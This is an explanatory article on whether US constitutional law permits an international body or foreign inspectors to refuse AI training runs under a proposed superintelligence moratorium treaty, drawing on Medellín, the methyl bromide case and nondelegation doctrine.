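# Constitutional limits on delegating AI licensing power to an international body

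## What international approval of AI training would involve

Constitutional limits on delegating AI licensing power determine whether a country may let an international body grant or refuse companies on its territory permission to train AI models. The issue arises from proposals to halt the most powerful AI training worldwide. These proposals usually allow some training to continue, so someone must decide which runs are permitted, and some drafters give that job to a treaty organization or to inspectors from another country. Most constitutions assume that officials who give orders to private parties answer to the country's own legislature, courts or ruling institutions, which is hard to reconcile with letting a foreign inspector stop a company's project. In the United States, the dispute is about who may exercise federal power. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows some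 transfers of power to international institutions. In China, the argument is mainly about state sovereignty.

### Why a halt needs exemptions

A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts an AI model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps. A training moratorium is an agreed stop to all runs above a certain size, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Its advocates mostly fear artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), which they believe nobody yet knows how to make safe.

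The size of a training run is a crude measure of its danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of a moratorium. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper describes limits on what models can do as preferable, but it instead limits FLOP, the number of arithmetic steps used in training, because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A model that learns to read tumor scans can take as many steps to train as one that learns to do AI research, so a ban without exceptions would stop work that few people think dangerous. An exemption is permission for a run that the general ban or limit would otherwise forbid.

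If each government grants exemptions to its own companies, other governments have reason to suspect leniency. Scher and colleagues expect similar mistrust over the chips used in training, and think Washington and Beijing will each assume that the other is hiding some. If a rival government decides, the applicant has to show its code to a government whose companies compete with it, and may wonder whether a refusal has more to do with market share than with safety. A neutral agency would ease both worries, but a company it refused might have trouble finding a court to hear its complaint.

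The main choice is between international approval, in which a treaty body decides whether a training run may proceed, and national approval, in which a state's own authority issues the binding permit or refusal. Approval is still national if an international body plays a part before or after the state's decision.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China and open to all other states, that would delay superintelligence for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. Article IV of their draft sorts training runs by size.

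| Size of the run | Rule | Who can say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free | No permission needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and written approval | A United States inspector and a Chinese inspector, both of them |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited unless a carve-out applies | The coalition's technical body, subject to veto |

The lower line, the Monitored Threshold, is about the amount of computation that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week. Together, those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. The upper line, the Strict Threshold, is a little below the roughly 3 x 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which is further training of a finished model. The draft's definition of post-training covers any training of a model that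 predates the agreement. Without that limit, a company could keep improving an old, large model.

For a run in the middle band, the state where the run will take place reports it in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. The report includes all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. The staff get supervised access to the data and may deny the run if that access is insufficient. Inspectors representing the United States and China visit the training facility to check that the code uses only techniques on a list that the Technical Body keeps. Both must approve in writing before training starts, and under the draft either "may withhold approval or require modifications." Article IV does not list grounds for refusal, require reasons or give the company an appeal. The agreement has a procedure for settling disputes, but the parties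 that commit to it are states.

Even after training has begun, the Technical Body can order a pause to one run or a whole class of runs if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior. The pause lasts until the Technical Body judges that training can safely continue.

Training above the Strict Threshold is allowed only under a carve-out. The Technical Body may authorize carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head, the Director-General, deems safe. The Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, at the pleasure of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Director-General can also change the thresholds immediately where delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues want the thresholds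 to be quick to change because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by roughly a factor of three each year, so a threshold fixed in the treaty text would soon be too high.

The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the Technical Body. The United States could veto a pause order against an American company, because the Technical Body issues it. Under the draft's wording, it could not veto a Chinese inspector's refusal, because that inspector acts for China. A training run in the middle band therefore needs both governments to agree.

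An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead gave the decision to a new International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start if the agency had not answered within thirty days, though the agency could extend that time without limit. Exemptions needed a two-thirds vote of the council, so no single country could block one. The drafters described themselves as "not well-versed in international law", and neither version works out how a refusal would take effect in a particular legal system. The change in design still matters for constitutional law, because the agency's staff would owe their loyalty to an organization that the refused company's own country had joined, whereas the inspectors in the later draft are agents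 of a foreign power.

### The diplomatic situation in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international body can approve or refuse a training run. The United States and China have begun talks on AI, and held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. She also quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue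 must not "drift toward global governance". President Trump went further a few days later and rejected any joint work with Xi on governing the technology, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026, from a Reuters dispatch). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails", but said the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and the same day he declared his opposition to strong regulation (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The published accounts of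 these talks do not mention permission for a company's training run.

Calls for a halt from outside government have become more numerous and more ambitious. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Scher and colleagues, who published their draft treaty in November 2025, accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Legal analysis of international approval is therefore hypothetical for now, but a government that wanted such a treaty quickly would have to answer the legal questions first.

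### A medical model and a refusal

Suppose a company wants to train a model to help doctors diagnose cancer from scans and patient records. Training the model from scratch will take 5 x 10^23 FLOP, which is fifty times the Monitored Threshold and half the Strict Threshold. The run would take 800 H100 chips about a week. (If the company had instead chosen to retrain a model older than the agreement, the post-training limit would have prohibited the run.) The company's government reports the run, the inspectors arrive, and one of them refuses to sign.

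If the company is American and the Chinese inspector refuses, a foreign government official has stopped an American project on American soil, possibly after the United States inspector approved it. If the company is Chinese, the American inspector can likewise stop its project in China. If the company is German, either inspector can stop its project. Germany is in a weaker position than the other two countries because it supplies no inspector and has no seat on the initial Executive Council, so it has no veto. The Council may invite other states into its deliberations or admit them as members, but the draft does not guarantee Germany either.

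The company could reasonably argue that the carve-outs exist for work like its own. A carve-out for medical technology can create a presumption that the Technical Body will approve training runs in the middle band. It is unclear from the text whether that presumption would also bind the two inspectors, who represent governments and not the Technical Body. The example assumes that it would not.

Suppose the company plans a larger run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's. This exceeds the Strict Threshold, so the company needs a carve-out. The Director-General must deem the activity safe, and then either the United States or China can veto the decision. Because the run also exceeds 10^22 FLOP, the draft seems to require the two inspectors' signatures as well. The company may therefore be refused by an international civil servant who declines to certify the project or by a government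 that vetoes it.

Inspection poses a particular difficulty for this company because its training data consist of patient records. Scher and colleagues include personal health information and trade secrets among the things their access rules should protect. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away, but they may still look at the data.

### What a refusal does in law

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Signing it usually shows only an intention to join. A state becomes bound by ratification, the formal act of consent, which in most countries first requires domestic approval. The United States requires the approval of two thirds of the senators voting, Germany requires a statute of the federal parliament for treaties of this kind, and China requires a decision of the National People's Congress Standing Committee. Ratification does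 not necessarily change a private company's legal obligations. Many treaties can do that only through implementing legislation, a domestic statute that puts the treaty's obligations into effect.

Scher and colleagues cite two examples of Congress passing laws to carry out a treaty. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for private firms. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Member states jointly decide on certain exemptions under that treaty.

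An inspector's refusal could take effect in any of three ways, and the German company shows how much depends on which one it is.

The refusal might bind only Germany. In that case, Germany has promised the other members that the training run will not happen. If the company trains its model anyway, Germany is in breach, and the other members can protest, impose sanctions or, under the draft, escalate to measures that disrupt the project. These consequences are serious, especially because the draft presumes that anyone who trains over the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. But the company has broken no German law, and police could seal the data center only if a German statute gave them the power to do so.

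The refusal might instead bind Germany and oblige it to act through its own law. Parliament would pass a statute requiring a license for large training runs, and a German ministry would deny the license after an inspector's refusal. If the ministry can weigh the inspector's objection and still grant the license, even though this would breach the treaty, the arrangement is national approval. If the statute leaves the ministry no choice, the inspector makes the decision and the ministry only issues it.

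Finally, the refusal might bind the company directly. It would then have domestic force, meaning that the country's own courts and officials must apply it to private persons. A court could order the company to stop based on the inspector's refusal alone, without any further decision by a ministry. A similar question arises in the United States about treaties themselves. American courts apply the provisions of a self-executing treaty directly, without a further statute.

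Lawyers use "international delegation" to mean any grant of authority by a state to an international body to make decisions that bind the state or people within it. A refusal to approve a training run can therefore rest on a delegation even if it binds only the state. The constitutional objections get stronger the more directly the decision binds the company.

The draft agreement could fit more than one of these possibilities, depending on how it is interpreted. Its ban is a promise between governments, since each state undertakes "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to train above the limits. The references to the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Clean Air Act suggest that Scher and colleagues expect each country to bind its companies by domestic statute. But the clauses on written approval and pause orders do not name the state as the party that must obey, so read literally,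 they could apply to whoever runs the data center.

The difference would matter most for pause orders. A refusal before training starts leaves a ministry time to act. A pause order comes when training is already under way, and if monitoring has found something alarming, training continues each day that officials spend on a domestic order. A treaty drafter who takes the danger seriously will want the order to bind the company as soon as it arrives. A country could arrange that with a standing statute that makes every such order enforceable on receipt, but the company's lawyers would first question whether the legislature had the power to pass it.

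## When an international decision counts as law inside the United States

An American court would first ask whether an inspector's refusal was domestic law, and only then whether Congress had power to enforce it. A treaty can bind the United States internationally without having the force of domestic law, and many treaty obligations never gain that force.

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause lists treaties, alongside the Constitution and federal statutes, as part of the "supreme Law of the Land". But *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality* (Bradley 2009) explains that, since the 1829 case *Foster v. Neilson*, lawyers have understood that courts may directly enforce only those treaty provisions that are self-executing. *Foster* concerned a treaty with Spain under which earlier grants of land "shall be ratified and confirmed". Chief Justice John Marshall read those words as a promise that Congress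 would pass an act confirming the grants, which meant the provision was not self-executing. Four years later, the Supreme Court saw a translation of the Spanish text indicating that the treaty confirmed the grants by its own force, and held that the same treaty was self-executing.

### A death sentence and a judgment from The Hague

The leading modern case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), concerned a decision by an international body. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who detain a foreigner to tell him that he may have his consulate notified. Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, in 1993 for murdering two teenage girls, and did not tell him this. A Texas court sentenced him to death. He did not complain about the omission until his conviction had become final on appeal, and the Texas courts held that this was too late.

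Mexico brought a case about Medellín and other prisoners before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. The United States had agreed to let the ICJ decide disputes under the convention. In its 2004 *Avena* judgment, the ICJ held that the United States had breached the convention and had to provide "review and reconsideration" of the convictions and sentences of 51 named Mexicans, regardless of state limits on late claims. The ICJ let the United States choose how to do this. President George W. Bush then issued a memorandum declaring that the country would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment. Texas's highest criminal court refused, holding that neither the judgment nor the memorandum was binding federal law. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed.

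Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, concluded that the treaties did not also make it binding on a Texas judge. Under the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions in cases to which it is a party. Roberts read this as a commitment by governments to act later, through their political branches. He found support in the Charter's remedy for noncompliance, a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He reasoned that the veto would have no effect if *Avena* were already law in Texas. Medellín was also not a party to the judgment, because only states can be parties before the ICJ. He and his supporters had not found any country that treats ICJ judgments as binding in its own courts.

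The memorandum did not help him either. The Supreme Court held that when the Senate has consented to a treaty that has no domestic effect, only Congress can give it that effect, by passing a statute. The president may use other lawful means to achieve compliance, but he cannot turn the treaty into domestic law on his own.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority was wrong to demand explicit wording about self-execution, and preferred to weigh each treaty and judgment in context. Roberts answered that senators could then never be sure what they were voting for. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, agrees with Breyer that the majority required more clarity than earlier cases had, but defends the result. Earlier cases mostly concerned rules that the president and Senate had approved, whereas *Avena* was a decision that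 an outside body made afterwards. On McGinnis's reading, courts should give such decisions domestic force only if American law clearly provides for it. This is an interpretation of the case rather than its holding, because the majority denied that it required any particular wording.

A treaty or statute can still give an international tribunal's decisions domestic effect. Roberts wrote that a treaty may do so if it is otherwise consistent with the Constitution, and that Congress could give ICJ judgments "wholesale effect" by legislation. Congress has already passed a statute that treats money awards from certain investment tribunals like state court judgments. A refusal to allow a training run is more like an injunction (an order to do something or to stop) than a money award. The Supreme Court noted that American courts do not generally enforce foreign injunctions, even against private parties.

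### The methyl bromide exemptions

An earlier case, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), is closer to the problem of AI training because it concerned exemptions that a treaty's members had granted from a general ban. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies' rules, decided the case. It was about methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. The gas also damages the ozone layer, and in 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005.

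Some growers had no good substitute, so the Montreal Protocol's ban does not apply "to the extent that the Parties decide" to permit uses they agree are critical. Congress had written the Protocol into the Clean Air Act, which allows the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

The EPA invited applications for 2005 and 2006 in May 2002. Its biologists and economists reviewed each one and chose which to include in a single national request. The United States sent that request to the Protocol's secretariat in February 2003, asking for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. Two international expert groups evaluated the requests from all countries and made a recommendation, but the member states deadlocked when they met that November. They approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States at an extraordinary meeting in March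 2004. New production and imports could supply 7,659 tonnes of that, and the remaining 1,283 tonnes had to come from existing stocks.

The members also required each government to make sure that users had taken every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their need, and that existing stocks could not meet it. In December 2004, the EPA issued its own rule, which gave American users legal permission. The rule allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new gas without subtracting existing stocks, and it let farmers without a critical use draw on those stocks too. The EPA did not disclose the size of the national stockpile, but the record suggested that it was at least as big as the entire American allocation for 2005.

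The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new gas would cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. The judges first dismissed the case because the risk to any one member of the group seemed trivial. On rehearing, they accepted that two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer because of the rule, and that this was enough for the group to sue.

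NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act allows only exemptions that are consistent with the Protocol, and that the Protocol allows only what its members decide to permit. The members had decided to permit certain amounts on certain conditions, so in NRDC's view a rule that disregarded the conditions exceeded the EPA's power under the Act. The dispute was about the conditions, and NRDC did not accuse the EPA of going over 8,942 tonnes.

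The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument at its third step. Judge Raymond Randolph held that the members' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. Nothing in the Protocol suggested that the decisions would bind domestic courts. The decisions also did not interpret an unclear phrase in the treaty, since it had no wording about conditions to interpret. Randolph called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce in contract law either. He also noted that the members had met again after the EPA's rule took effect, to settle the exemptions for 2006, and had not started the Protocol's procedure against countries that fail to comply.

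Randolph reasoned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. American courts tend to avoid a reading of a statute that would raise serious constitutional questions when another plausible reading would not. The D.C. Circuit therefore read the Act and the Protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment".

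Randolph gave a hypothetical example in which the United States, Germany and France ratify a treaty to conserve fossil fuel, but the treaty does not specify how. Their representatives later meet at the United Nations and agree on a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour on major highways. Randolph wrote that no one would say this agreement had made United States law.

The speed-limit analogy is weaker than it looks. Cotter (2008), in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*, replies that the imaginary treaty does not mention speed limits, whereas the Protocol bans methyl bromide by name and has its members decide on exemptions. He considers both the treaty and the statute clear, and argues that the requirement of agreement would be meaningless if a country could set its own exemptions. Some of Cotter's other arguments fail. He relies on a clause that makes the members' decisions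 "binding on all Parties", but that clause covers formal adjustments to the Protocol, and both sides in the lawsuit accepted that the exemption decisions were not adjustments. His claim that treaties need no statute to become law is inconsistent with *Medellin*. His reply to the speed-limit example holds up better because it concerns what Congress chose to put in the Clean Air Act.

### How far the ruling reaches

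The D.C. Circuit left open whether Congress can make international decisions binding. Randolph wrote that the judges "need not confront" that question because their reading of the statute avoided it. A case note published by the American Society of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), treats the constitutional passage as dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the result and do not bind later courts.

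Senior Judge Harry Edwards joined the result but described the holding as "precise and limited". He thought it was enough that the Protocol did not make the decisions binding in domestic courts and that the decisions did not interpret any ambiguous treaty language. He expressly left open what would happen if the United States agreed in a treaty to abide by an international tribunal's rulings. The Supreme Court answered part of that question nineteen months later in *Medellin*. Such an agreement does not by itself give a tribunal's rulings domestic force, but a suitably worded treaty or statute might. *Medellin* therefore supports the result in the methyl bromide case, but it counts against any broad claim that international decisions can never bind American courts. McGinnis observes that all the justices in *Medellin* appeared to assume that some legislative process could give the ICJ this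 authority.

The adjustments pose a harder problem for Randolph's reasoning. Parties to the Protocol can adjust the required reductions without a new round of ratification, and Congress defined "Montreal Protocol" in the Clean Air Act to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto". In a comment on *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, John Knox asked how the court would treat a claim that the EPA had violated an adjustment. A judge could hardly call an adjustment a political commitment when the treaty makes it binding and the statute includes it. Yet enforcing it would raise the constitutional problem that the D.C. Circuit tried to avoid.

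Congress was more cautious about the phase-out of methyl bromide itself. After the 1997 adjustment, it told the EPA to end production on a schedule no stricter than the Protocol's "as in effect on October 21, 1998". Congress therefore knew what schedule it was adopting, and later changes by the treaty's members could not tighten the US schedule. But Congress tied the exemptions to a treaty that let its members decide the exempt amounts later.

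Duncan Hollis, who had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the meetings in 2003 and 2004, objected in the same Opinio Juris post that the court had overlooked an intermediate possibility, that the members' decisions could bind the United States under international law even if its courts could not enforce them. Rulings of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body work this way, and Hollis had never heard anyone at the negotiations suggest that the exemption decisions had no legal force. He feared that the judgment would allow the EPA to disregard the limits altogether. Knox agreed that the court had overlooked this possibility but doubted that it applied in this case, since Congress had made consistency with the Protocol a condition of the EPA's power.

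Knox's doubt exposes a gap in the judgment. Without a decision by the members, the Protocol's limit for methyl bromide was zero. The EPA could allow 7,659 tonnes of new gas only because the members had raised the limit, so their decision must have had some effect under the Clean Air Act. One way to reconcile this with the holding is to treat the decision as a fact on which the EPA's statutory power depended, not as a law. On that view, a court might still stop the EPA from allowing 9,000 tonnes of new gas but decline to enforce the conditions. The judges did not reach a related question mentioned in the case note, which was whether the members could attach conditions at all or could only permit or refuse production.

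### Bradley's presumption

Curtis Bradley, a professor of American foreign relations law, favors a general rule that would have the same outcome in most such cases. His chapter *Decisions and Orders of International Institutions* considers how far courts could ease constitutional concerns by presuming that international bodies' decisions are not self-executing. Under this presumption, a decision would bind the United States internationally, but American courts would not apply it until Congress had acted. Daugirdas (2013), in *Bradley Book Symposium*, reports that Bradley endorses the rule because it passes international decisions through "the filter of the U.S. democratic process".

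The argument rests on accountability for new law. Voters cannot remove the staff of an international agency, but if the agency's decision has no domestic force, Congress or the president must choose to put it into effect, and voters can hold them to account for that choice. McGinnis therefore thinks that only delegations with binding force under American law raise serious questions of domestic legality. Some scholars object that an international obligation puts pressure on Congress even when no court will enforce it. McGinnis replies that many foreign acts affect the United States without anyone regarding them as an exercise of American power. This reply is legally sound, but a Congress that faces sanctions for every breach may not feel politically free to choose.

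In Opinio Juris' *Bradley Book Symposium* (2013), Julian Ku, whose work on delegation Randolph had cited, agrees with Bradley's approach. He and John Yoo, another law professor, would go further and presume that most modern treaties are not self-executing unless they expressly provide otherwise. Ku also acknowledges, as Bradley does, that the method leaves some difficulties. It does not deal with treaty amendments that take effect without fresh consent, or with the panels that the North American Free Trade Agreement set up to review American decisions on trade duties. Congress had approved that agreement by statute, and the panels made binding rulings on whether American companies could obtain extra duties against Mexican and Canadian exporters. A presumption about treaties that do not specify whether they are self-executing does not help once Congress has chosen to give an outside body this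 power.

The main practical objection, made by Daugirdas, is that Congress is slow. States set up international bodies so that rules can change as knowledge improves, without a new treaty each time. If every change needs an act of Congress, the United States will often be in breach simply because Congress was busy or divided. Bradley accepts that legislating is difficult, but the two disagree about whether the resulting delay is a fault in the system or something to accept in exchange for democratic control.

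### The refused training run

Suppose the American company wants to train its cancer model with 5 x 10^23 FLOP. The United States has ratified the draft agreement but passed no statute, and the American inspector has signed but the Chinese inspector refuses. In the draft's central promise, each state "undertakes" not to permit unauthorized training, the same verb the United Nations Charter uses. Under *Medellin*, a court would probably read this as a commitment by the government to act later. The company could train its model without breaking American law, although the United States would be in breach of the agreement. A presidential memorandum could not stop the company unless some other law already gave the president power over it.

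Another part of the reasoning in *Medellin* applies to only some decisions under the draft. Roberts thought the American veto in the Security Council showed that ICJ judgments had no automatic effect. The United States could likewise veto a pause order, but it could not veto the Chinese inspector's refusal. To argue that the refusal has no automatic effect, the company would have to rely on the draft's wording.

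The drafters could remove the doubt by adding a clause that gives a refusal the force of law in every member state and requires domestic courts to enforce it. If the Senate consented to that clause, the treaty would satisfy even McGinnis's demand for a clear statement and would rebut Bradley's presumption. A judge would then have to decide whether the Constitution permits such a treaty. The drafters could also leave the matter to Congress, which might pass any of the three kinds of statute that Daugirdas distinguishes.

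Congress could pass a separate act for each international decision. This would plainly leave lawmaking to Congress, but it would be too slow for a pause order. The company's run takes about a week on 800 chips, so it would almost certainly end before both houses voted.

Congress could instead allow, but not require, a department to carry out international refusals. The Commerce Department, for example, might consider the Chinese inspector's objection and then grant or deny a license itself. If it granted the license, an advocacy group that sued to stop the run could expect the same answer NRDC received, provided the statute resembled the Clean Air Act. If it denied the license, the company would gain nothing by showing that the Chinese refusal was not law, because the denial would come from an American department acting under an American statute. Daugirdas warns that such statutes strengthen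 the executive at Congress's expense and that Congress may be reluctant to pass them. *Major Questions About International Agreements* adds that the Supreme Court's recent limits on agency power could lead to challenges against them, but argues that courts should treat international agreements differently.

The remaining possibility is a statute that commits the country in advance, for example by making it an offense to carry out any run above 10^22 FLOP without written approval from both inspectors. Congress would have left no room for a milder reading, so a court could no longer use one to avoid the constitutional question. The company's lawyers would cite the D.C. Circuit's warning about giving lawmaking power to international bodies. The government would answer that the warning was not part of the holding, and that Roberts expected that Congress could give ICJ judgments wholesale effect.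 Daugirdas reads the methyl bromide judgment as casting doubt on all such statutes and thinks the judges were mistaken.

The difference between an inspector refusing a run and only requiring changes to it would matter here too. A required change, such as removing a training technique, resembles the conditions that the D.C. Circuit would not enforce under the Clean Air Act. A refusal is closer to the limit on tonnage, which the EPA obeyed and the court never had to rule on. If a statute mentioned only "approval," the company could argue that it was free to ignore the changes an inspector demanded, so Congress would need to cover both refusals and required changes expressly.

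Even a clear statute would go further than the one that worried the D.C. Circuit. The Protocol's members reached their methyl bromide decisions by consensus, so the United States had agreed to the conditions that NRDC wanted to enforce. The Chinese inspector, acting alone, could refuse the cancer model over American objections and without giving a reason.

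## Whether Congress may give an international body power to make rules

If a statute made it a crime to train above 10^22 FLOP without written approval from both inspectors, a court would have to decide whether Congress had power to pass it. The American company, refused by the Chinese inspector, would rely on the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. It would argue that the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and that choosing which training runs are illegal and which are exempt is an exercise of that power. It would add that Congress may leave such choices to federal agencies because the president, Congress and the courts can control them, but may not leave them to a Chinese inspector or the staff of a treaty organization, whom no one in Washington controls.

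Nobody disputes the starting point, which comes from Article I of the Constitution. Every later step is open to challenge.

### The intelligible principle test

Federal agencies could do very little if Congress itself had to write every rule about private conduct. The Supreme Court therefore lets Congress leave some decisions to others if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for them to follow. The Court used this test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) to uphold a statute that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs between the United States and other countries. An official who follows such a principle is carrying out the law, even if the result looks like a new rule to the people who must obey it.

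The Court has found Congress's guidance insufficient in only two cases, both in 1935. In one, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state limits, without indicating when he should do so. In the other, it had let him approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries and had barely defined what was fair. Since then the justices have accepted instructions as loose as setting "just and reasonable" rates. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, says they have been lenient because judges have no clear rule for deciding how much discretion is too much, and because a strict answer could mean rebuilding large parts of the federal government.

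In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers asked the Supreme Court to abandon the intelligible principle test, under which no statute had been struck down in some ninety years, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. The case concerned a fund that makes phone and internet service affordable across the country. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund, and Congress left it to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to work out how much. The Court kept the test and upheld the fund by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to consider whether a service could be offered at an affordable rate, and to base its policy on principles such as access for rural and low-income customers. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion found that these instructions gave the agency both a general policy and limits on its discretion.

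In June 2026, the Supreme Court passed up another chance to revisit its century-old test for delegation. A Georgia refrigerants company had challenged a 2020 law that requires an 85 percent cut in the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerant gases, by 2036. According to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*, the Court declined to hear the case, which left the test unchanged. Declining a case sets no precedent.

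A federal department could therefore probably set training thresholds. Congress might direct the Commerce Department to choose the highest limit that would still prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and to consider how efficient training methods had become. That instruction is more precise than "just and reasonable". The test permits the department to lower a threshold, even though doing so would turn lawful work into a crime, which is lawmaking in the everyday sense.

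Justice Clarence Thomas drew the line differently in his solo dissent in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court case about President Trump's tariffs. In his view, Congress may freely delegate many of its powers, including those over armies, patents and foreign trade, but not the power to make general rules that private people must obey on pain of losing life, liberty or property. Thomas regards importing goods as a privilege that the government may grant or withhold, so his theory favored the president in the tariff case. It would probably favor the company here, because a domestic business that trains a model on its own chips is using its own property. Thomas also places foreign affairs outside the doctrine, and the government would argue that a limit agreed with China belongs there. But he describes the forbidden category as rules that bind persons or property within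 the nation, which a training limit does.

### Control over the body that receives the power

The company has a better argument about who would receive the power. The president appoints the heads of federal agencies and can often dismiss them, while Congress sets the agencies' budgets and can rewrite their instructions. An international organization's staff are largely free of these controls. The United States may pay only a fraction of the organization's budget (22 percent of the United Nations' in 2005), and leaving the organization may breach international law.

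Julian Ku, who also supports Bradley's presumption, concludes that courts should examine international delegations more strictly than domestic ones. He argues that an organization needs legitimacy to put its rules into effect, and that international organizations have little because voters have so little influence over them. He also argues that Congress cannot give them its own legitimacy if the transfer departs from the Constitution's structure. He proposes, among other things, a "super-strong" requirement of clear wording. The criminal statute would probably meet that requirement because its wording on the two inspectors is unmistakable. The company would therefore need a court willing to limit what Congress can do even when its wording is clear.

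*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* argues that giving power to an international body should be treated like giving it to a domestic agency. The objection that someone other than Congress is legislating applies equally to the Environmental Protection Agency. Nor is control necessarily weaker, since an international body may be under more control than a domestic one. The Montreal Protocol's members had to agree unanimously on methyl bromide exemptions, which gave the president a veto over every decision. Organizations that want to keep the United States as a member also have reason to heed its wishes, and Congress can refuse to give power to a badly designed body. Judges have no special skill at telling good delegations from bad. Kristina Daugirdas had likewise argued in 2007 that the nondelegation doctrine does not bar statutes that implement international decisions.

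Some of these replies apply to the draft agreement's pause orders, which the United States could veto, but not to the Chinese inspector's refusal, which the United States could not veto. The inspector also lacks an organization's motive to keep a valued member content, and Beijing might even benefit if an American company lost a year.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court weakened another of the note's replies by overruling *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from dismissal. The note had cited that case to show that courts tolerate power outside the president's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the ruling probably also ends such protection at other commissions that wield executive power. Justices who insist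 that the president control the FTC are unlikely to consider a foreign inspector's independence harmless.

Edward Swaine, another scholar of foreign relations law, took an intermediate position in 2004. He agrees with the critics that these delegations differ from ordinary lawmaking, since no one country can easily control a body that answers to many, and treaty commitments are hard to undo. But he thinks the same features can serve a constitutional purpose, because an international body can help keep the national government from becoming too strong, much as federalism does by dividing power between Washington and the states. He still considers some delegations problematic. His comparison works better for an organization with many members than for a draft that splits approval between the United States and China, its main rival. Americans also elect their state governments but have no say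 in who runs China.

Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, adds that critics exaggerate the loss of sovereignty because they overlook consent. States agree to these arrangements, often to achieve something they could not achieve alone, and a worldwide limit on AI training would be an example. Consent is a good answer to the complaint that foreigners are imposing rules on the United States, but a weaker one to the company's complaint that the American institutions that consented had no right to give this power away.

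### McGinnis's two-thirds rule

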